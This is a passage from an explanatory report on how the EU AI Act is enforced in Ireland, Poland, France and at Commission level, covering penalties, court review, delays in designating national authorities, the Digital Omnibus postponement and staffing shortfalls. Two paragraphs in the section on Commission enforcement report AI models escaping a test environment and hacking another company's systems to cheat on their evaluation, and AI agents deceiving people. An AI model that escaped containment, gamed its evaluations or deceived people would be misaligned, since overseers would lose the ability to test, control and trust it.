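If an authority finds a breach, it can prohibit the system, seize products or issue a notice telling the company to comply. It normally needs a decision from an independent adjudicator to impose a fine. The AI Office nominates adjudicators, and the minister must appoint them unless they lack the qualifications or independence for the job. Under the AI Act, a company that uses a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

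No fine takes effect until the High Court confirms it. The company has 28 working days to appeal, and the court can annul the decision for a serious error or an unfair procedure. If the company does not appeal, the authority must still ask the court for confirmation. The court must then accept the adjudicator's findings of fact. It must confirm the decision unless there is a fundamental and manifest error of law or the fine is clearly excessive, although it can send the case back in the interests of justice.

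This resembles the system that has left the DPC with billions of euros in uncollected fines. The new Act tries to limit delay by letting a company that loses its appeal go to the Court of Appeal only if the High Court gives permission, on a point of law of exceptional public importance. But the High Court can still refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, and a case there has held up many of the DPC's fines.

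Two regulators will follow their own procedures. The Central Bank will use its existing sanctions system, and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission will decide on infringements and fines itself. Ireland will therefore have three ways of penalising a breach of the same EU law, depending on which authority takes the case.

Some of the criminal penalties are surprisingly low. A provider that refuses an authority access to its documentation, data or source code faces at most a "class A" fine (€5,000), six months in prison, or both. The same maximum applies to ignoring a prohibition notice. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the prison term may be a better deterrent, because directors and managers can be personally liable if they consented to the offence or wilfully neglected their duties. Obstructing an inspector carries a higher maximum of €250,000 and five years in prison.

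The Act will also make it hard for outsiders to measure enforcement. Disclosing an adjudicator's finding before the authority publishes it is an offence, and the authority may publish the finding only after the court confirms it. Freedom of information law covers only the AI Office's general administration. ICCL's 2021 report on GDPR enforcement relied on freedom of information requests to count draft decisions, so a similar study of AI enforcement in Ireland could be much harder.

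### What ICCL asked for and what it got

The table sets ICCL's main requests to the Irish government, from its July 2024 submission onwards, against the system that Ireland set up.

| ICCL's request | Ireland's system |
|---|---|
| Existing product and financial regulators supervise AI in their own sectors | Yes |
| A central body, such as the DPC, enforces the prohibitions and most other high-risk rules | No. Enforcement is spread over many regulators, and the AI Office only coordinates |
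| Technical experts whom all authorities can call on | Partly. The AI Office must help authorities get expertise, but nothing fixes how many experts it employs |
| An expert pool free of conflicts of interest | Partly. The office can hire advisers, and board members must declare their interests |
| Separate staff for regulatory sandboxes | Mostly. The AI Office runs them, while other bodies enforce the law |
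| Resources for the fundamental rights bodies | None at the time of ICCL's survey |
| An independent AI office with its own commissioner and budget | Partly. It is independent in law, but has a board and chief executive, and ministers approve its staffing |

The second refusal matters most because it separates the technical experts from the power to act against the most harmful systems. An authority that suspects that an employer's hiring software discriminates may have to ask the AI Office for help testing it, and the office cannot open a case on its own if the authority does nothing.

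The government defends its model by arguing that sector regulators already have the relevant experience. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) says the distributed model "builds on Ireland's strong regulatory foundations". The argument is convincing for products, since the health products regulator knows far more about medical devices than a new AI agency would. It is less convincing for the AI Act's prohibitions, because manipulation by a recommender system doesn't belong to any traditional sector. Jean Carberry, an official at the department, said the AI Office would make enforcement coherent and help authorities interpret the law, according to the Law Society Gazette.

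The government also favours a gradual approach. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment says the authorities' powers progress from "cooperative compliance" through prohibition and seizure to fines and prosecution. Many regulators work this way, and it saves time when a company is willing to fix a problem. But critics of the DPC have good reason to be wary of this approach, because the DPC settled most of its cross-border complaints without a formal decision. ICCL's Johnny Ryan points to the DPC's action over Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's company X. He says the DPC moved unusually quickly but then accepted a settlement that seems to have collapsed.

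### The call for Ireland to step aside

In 2026 Ryan went further and argued in the Irish Examiner's *Ireland is big tech’s lapdog* that Ireland should recuse itself from every negotiation on technology and digital sovereignty. On 1 July Ireland took over the six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation. The presidency chairs the meetings and has a lot of control over their pace. The news site EUobserver had published an interview on 26 May making the case for recusal, according to the press list in AI Accountability Lab's *Open letter calling for Ireland to recuse itself from digital matters*.

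As evidence, Ryan notes that three US firms paid almost half of Ireland's corporate tax in 2024. He also notes that Niamh Sweeney, the newest data protection commissioner, used to be Meta's senior lobbyist in Ireland, and that her predecessor, Helen Dixon, had just joined a law firm that acts for Meta against the DPC. Ryan also cites a leaked Facebook memo about a 2013 meeting, when Ireland last held the presidency and the EU was negotiating the GDPR. Facebook's executives left the meeting believing that the Irish prime minister, Enda Kenny, would use Ireland's "significant influence" to help them.

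This is a serious conflict of interest, but most of the evidence concerns motive. The memo records what Facebook thought Kenny had promised, and a former lobbyist may still be a strict regulator. One of Ryan's strongest points is also already out of date. He wrote that Ireland had not completed any EU inquiry into Google apart from amicable settlements, but the DPC fined Google in September.

On 9 July more than 50 academics, including Ryan, an adjunct professor at University College Dublin, repeated the demand in an open letter and extended it to tax policy. They proposed that Lithuania, the next country to hold the presidency, run the negotiations instead. Ireland did not step aside, and Burke rejected the charge at a press conference, saying that this was Ireland's eighth presidency and that it had "a very strong track record of being an independent, honest broker". *The Irish Presidency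 of the Council of the European Union Should Welcome* (Dempsey and Marchese, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Micheál Martin, also insisted that Ireland would be an honest broker.

Countries do not normally give up chairing EU negotiations because their interests are at stake. Tech Policy Press' *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe’s Digital Agenda Is Really Set* notes that France chaired sensitive farm policy negotiations in 2022, although it is the EU's largest agricultural producer and receives the most farm funding. There were no comparable calls for France to withdraw. Ireland was therefore following ordinary practice, though the precedent doesn't show that the practice is good.

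In September the privacy organisation noyb obtained an Irish presidency draft that would let companies train AI on personal data without consent, by relying on their "legitimate interest". Member states had removed the clause on AI from the main text in June. Ireland put it back, and a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory said the new version went further than the Commission's proposal. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) reports that Germany and other large countries informally support the idea. Barry Colfer of the Institute of International and European Affairs in Dublin told the newspaper that Ireland's position was "not unique". A spokesperson for the presidency said it was working to reduce burdens on business while fully upholding privacy, and declined to say whether Ireland was an honest broker.

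The dispute matters for AI enforcement mainly because of who runs that enforcement in Ireland, since the draft concerns data protection law and chairing Council meetings does not involve enforcing the AI Act. As minister, Burke chooses the AI Office's first board and must approve its staffing, and he is himself a market surveillance authority. Soon after the academics' letter appeared, photographs emerged of him dining with Meta executives at the US ambassador's residence in Dublin. According to an Irish Independent report quoted by Dempsey and Marchese, the purpose was to discuss "the digital agenda for Ireland's EU presidency".

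## AI Act enforcement across the EU since August 2025

The AI Act required every member state to designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority by 2 August 2025. Ireland designated its first regulators on time, although it was almost a year late in setting its penalties. Most other countries missed the deadline for designating regulators. On 23 July, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, 13 of the 27 member states had announced no authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law.

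The same study found several reasons for the delays. In France, deciding which body should get which powers reportedly took months. Luxembourg's parliament was still working on a bill when the deadline passed. Germany's early election slowed down the whole government.

### How many countries have designated authorities

Counts published since the deadline are easy to misread because they measure different things:

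- In the weeks after the deadline, only seven countries had appointed an AI regulator, according to ECO's *Portugal is not alone*.
- In early 2026, nine countries had officially designated their authorities, ten had drafts or formal proposals, and eight had announced nothing official. interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority* takes these figures from a tracker run by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.
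- In March 2026, the Commission's public list had "single points of contact" for eight countries, as Marcelin notes. These are the authorities that deal with the public and with Brussels. A version of the list from around that time, on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marks three of the eight as awaiting final adoption.
- On 17 June 2026, nine countries had designated both kinds of authority, 12 had designated one or published plans, and six had designated neither, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that runs a website about the Act.

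The Commission's list is probably too short, since it left out Denmark and Finland, whose laws were already in force. Trackers can also overstate readiness. The Future of Life Institute credits Ireland with 15 market surveillance authorities, although the regulations it cites designated nine. The institute understates Spain's readiness, counting it as only partly ready because its notifying authority is still a proposal, although Spain set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023, before any other member state.

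By late 2026 at least ten countries had designated both kinds of authority. Nine had done so by June, and the tenth was Poland, whose law took effect in August. The six that had designated neither by June were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Germany, France and the Netherlands had only draft laws at that point, so a large part of the EU's population lived in countries without a complete set of AI regulators.

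Governments did much better at naming the fundamental rights bodies, and all 27 had done so by June. This was easier because the bodies already existed, and ICCL's survey in Ireland suggests that naming them need not cost a government anything. The number per country ranges from one in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

### Poland's single regulator and France's fourteen

Of the 19 countries that had chosen or proposed a model by early 2026, 17 divided market surveillance among several existing regulators, according to interface. France plans to use 14 bodies, with its directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control coordinating them. Poland and Lithuania each chose a single authority, and Poland was the only country to create a new one, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI).

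Poland's digital ministry argued that one authority would be cheaper than many regulators each building up their own expertise. AI specialists are scarce, and the ministry expected separate regulators to compete for the same few people. ICCL had the same worry about recruitment in 2022. KRiBSI's members include representatives of the competition, telecoms, financial and broadcasting regulators, to bring in knowledge of those sectors.

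In September 2025 the ministry proposed spending 448 million zloty (about €105 million) over ten years and setting up a separate office with 100 staff by 2027. That is four times the most staff the Commission had thought any country would need when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. The finance ministry objected that the AI Act did not require a new central body. The government then dropped the separate office and cut the ten-year budget by 38%, to about 278 million zloty (€65 million).

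KRiBSI now depends on the digital ministry for its support staff. The February 2026 draft also removed the chair's exclusive authority over personnel in the unit that would do the daily work, leaving that authority with the ministry's director general. Króliński points out in *The AI Act's enforcement gap* that the ministry would administer the staff and budget of a body meant to independently oversee the ministry's policy area. The law requires employees acting for KRiBSI to act independently, but they may find that hard if the ministry controls their careers.

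Its first chair, Pamela Krzypkowska, was still a department director at the digital ministry in 2025. The lower house of parliament appointed her on 18 September 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). Poland and Ireland have ended up with a similar weakness, since ministries in both countries have a lot of influence over who works for the new body. A former official may well be independent, though, and Krzypkowska has a five-year term.

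France's model divides the work among 14 bodies that have other duties, which makes budgets and staff harder to track, and each body will need people who understand AI. The advantage, as in Ireland, is that these regulators already know their sectors. France still had only a proposal in June 2026, two months before Poland's law took effect, even though its model does not require a new institution.

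### The Commission and the late governments

The European Commission usually deals with a government that misses a deadline in EU law through an infringement procedure, which starts with a formal letter and can end at the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission warns on its website that it "may" open one against any country that fails to designate a market surveillance authority. Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission's digital department, wrote to governments asking for a full list of their authorities and the powers of each.

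The Commission does not appear to have opened an infringement case over missing AI authorities. None had become widely known by early December 2026, 16 months after the deadline. According to ECO, the AI Board, where national representatives coordinate their work on the Act, postponed its September 2025 meeting by five weeks because so many countries had missed the deadline.

One possible explanation is that the Commission hesitates to take governments to court because it needs their support in the Council, as Zenner and Koomen (2026) argue in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*. They are writing about EU digital law in general and offer no specific evidence about the AI Act. A simpler possible explanation is that the Commission was about to propose changing the Act's timetable, and suing governments for missing part of it would have looked odd.

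In a letter published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, 31 civil society organisations said that talk of postponing the Act made governments reluctant to spend money on implementing it, and that the resulting delays then became an argument for postponement. They asked the Commission to press governments to pass laws, designate authorities and fund them. ICCL did not sign the letter, but Kris Shrishak had already written in a letter about TikTok that the delays left people with nowhere to complain about prohibited practices.

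The letter overstates the problem by listing the duties for general-purpose AI models among the rules that nobody could enforce because authorities were missing. Only the Commission can enforce those duties, and its power to do so did not begin until August 2026.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them until harmonised standards were available, but no later than 2 December 2027. Companies can follow these technical specifications to show that their systems meet the law. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the latest date would be 2 August 2028, a year after the original date.

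The European Parliament's draft report kept both dates but made them fixed deadlines. The EU then adopted the postponement, so the rules for AI in hiring, education and credit scoring will apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

Besides providing legal certainty, fixed dates prevent slow work on the standards from delaying the law further, which could have happened under the Commission's version. Companies help write the standards, and the 31 organisations blame industry for much of the delay in finishing them.

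The EU postponed only parts of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026). Since 2 December 2026, the Act's prohibited practices have also included "undressing" apps and tools that create images of child sexual abuse.

Marcelin describes the Commission's proposal to give its EU AI Office a wider role. That role would cover TikTok, as one of the largest online platforms. Brussels would then mainly handle a complaint like ICCL's about TikTok's recommender system, and Ireland's choice of regulators would matter less to the case.

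The Commission mainly argued that the rules would otherwise apply before anyone was ready. Its consultations had found that many countries were late in designating authorities, and it wanted to reduce the burden on businesses and make Europe more competitive. Without standards, a small company that makes hiring software would have to work out for itself what "appropriate" human oversight means, and in many countries it would have no regulator to ask. Gabriela Bar, a Polish lawyer quoted by Rzeczpospolita, says the difficulty is often in applying a very general rule to a particular system.

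The objection is that the EU rewarded the governments that had ignored the deadline. Countries with no authority in place gained more than a year before the high-risk rules would make that gap apparent, while countries that had passed laws, such as Denmark and Italy, gained nothing. People whom a hiring system treats unfairly will also have to wait longer for the protections the Act promised them. Zenner and Koomen also argue that the EU misread its problem, because influential reports on European competitiveness had found both fragmented rules and weak enforcement, but the EU concluded mainly that there was too much regulation.

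The missing standards are the best argument for delay, because companies could not fix that problem individually. The missing authorities are a much weaker argument, because governments could have fixed that themselves. The bans on prohibited practices have applied since February 2025 and do not depend on any standard, so the postponement does not excuse a country that still has nobody to enforce them.

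### The Commission's own enforcement

The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

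Few people are available to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible had 36 staff in late July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late September the New York Times put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people. The two figures may describe the same unit, so they are weak evidence that it grew. Neither covers the whole AI Office, and other staff also work on the Act.

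Even so, the team is small for the job of assessing the most capable models from the world's largest AI companies. By comparison, Poland's digital ministry originally wanted 100 people for one national regulator. Zenner and Koomen report that the Commission is also understaffed for supervising the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, with a 76% shortfall.

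In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. The New York Times called this a murky area for enforcement, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. More staff would help the AI Office investigate such incidents, but would not give it powers that the Act does not provide.

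Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, criticised the Commission after the hacking incidents. He said its working methods were unsuited to such fast-moving technology and enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Voss belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so he is not an obvious opponent. But he spoke less than two months after the powers began, which is very early to judge a regulator by its results.

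The Commission seems not to have answered Voss directly. Around the same time, Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, told a conference that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. According to Uuk, she also cited that summer's cases of AI agents escaping their environments and deceiving people. Her remarks show that the Commission takes the risk seriously, but they do not address Voss's complaint about how it works.

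*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, is the one report of early action. According to the article, the Commission sent information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September. The Commission does not appear to have confirmed this publicly, so the claim needs better evidence. If it is true, the Commission began using its powers within a month of gaining them. However, an information request is only the start of an investigation, and many never lead to a penalty.

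Political pressure, as well as staff numbers, could hold the Commission back. Zenner and Koomen argue that it cannot enforce digital law independently while it is also negotiating with the United States on trade and security. They say that in 2025 it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act after US tariff threats, and that in early 2026 von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine against Google. They propose a separate enforcement agency. These cases concern other laws, but many of the same companies make general-purpose AI models, so for these models a cautious Commission would pose a risk similar to the lenient Irish regulator that ICCL had warned about.

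### First complaints in Poland

Poland gives an early view of how national enforcement may work. Complaints were already reaching the regulator, KRiBSI, in September, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), although the formal complaints procedure began only on 28 October. The rules on inspections and penalties took effect around the same time. By early November, KRiBSI had held its first meeting and opened an online page for complaints.

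At a Senate hearing reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026), Krzypkowska said the first inspections should cover systems that assess employees' emotions at work, which the Act prohibits in most cases, as well as undressing apps and tools that create images of child abuse. These are sensible first targets because the bans already apply, so the regulator does not have to wait for the postponed high-risk rules.

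At the same hearing, Krzypkowska called regulatory sandboxes a priority and presented KRiBSI mainly as a body that would help companies as well as enforce the law. ICCL had warned that advisory work could take staff away from enforcement, and Polish law makes this more likely. A company can ask KRiBSI for a binding opinion on how the law applies to its product, including one it has not launched. KRiBSI has 30 days to reply, or 60 in a complicated case, and if it misses the deadline, the company's own interpretation stands.

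This is useful for companies that want certainty, and KRiBSI will publish the opinions in anonymised form so others can learn from them. But it also means a staff shortage could directly help a company with a doubtful interpretation. A sensible manager at KRiBSI would assign its few available experts to these requests first, since a late investigation has no such automatic consequence.

No national authority is widely known to have fined anyone under the AI Act. This is weak evidence of lenient enforcement, because many countries still lack some of the required authorities and most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Complaints and investigations can also go on for a long time before they become public.

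### Forum shopping is still untested

There is no clear evidence yet that any company has chosen a country because of its AI regulator. Zenner and Koomen say that the EU's fragmented digital rules encourage forum shopping, but they give no example under the AI Act. A company would currently struggle to identify a lenient regulator, because so many have barely started work or do not exist.

Poland's binding opinions could give companies a reason to prefer Poland over other countries, especially if KRiBSI is often late in replying. Their value would be limited, however, because an opinion binds only KRiBSI and the bodies it consulted, and another country's authority could still act against the same product under the AI Act's cross-border procedure. It should become clearer whether companies choose countries on this basis after December 2027, when authorities can enforce the rules for high-risk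 uses and companies can see which authorities do so.
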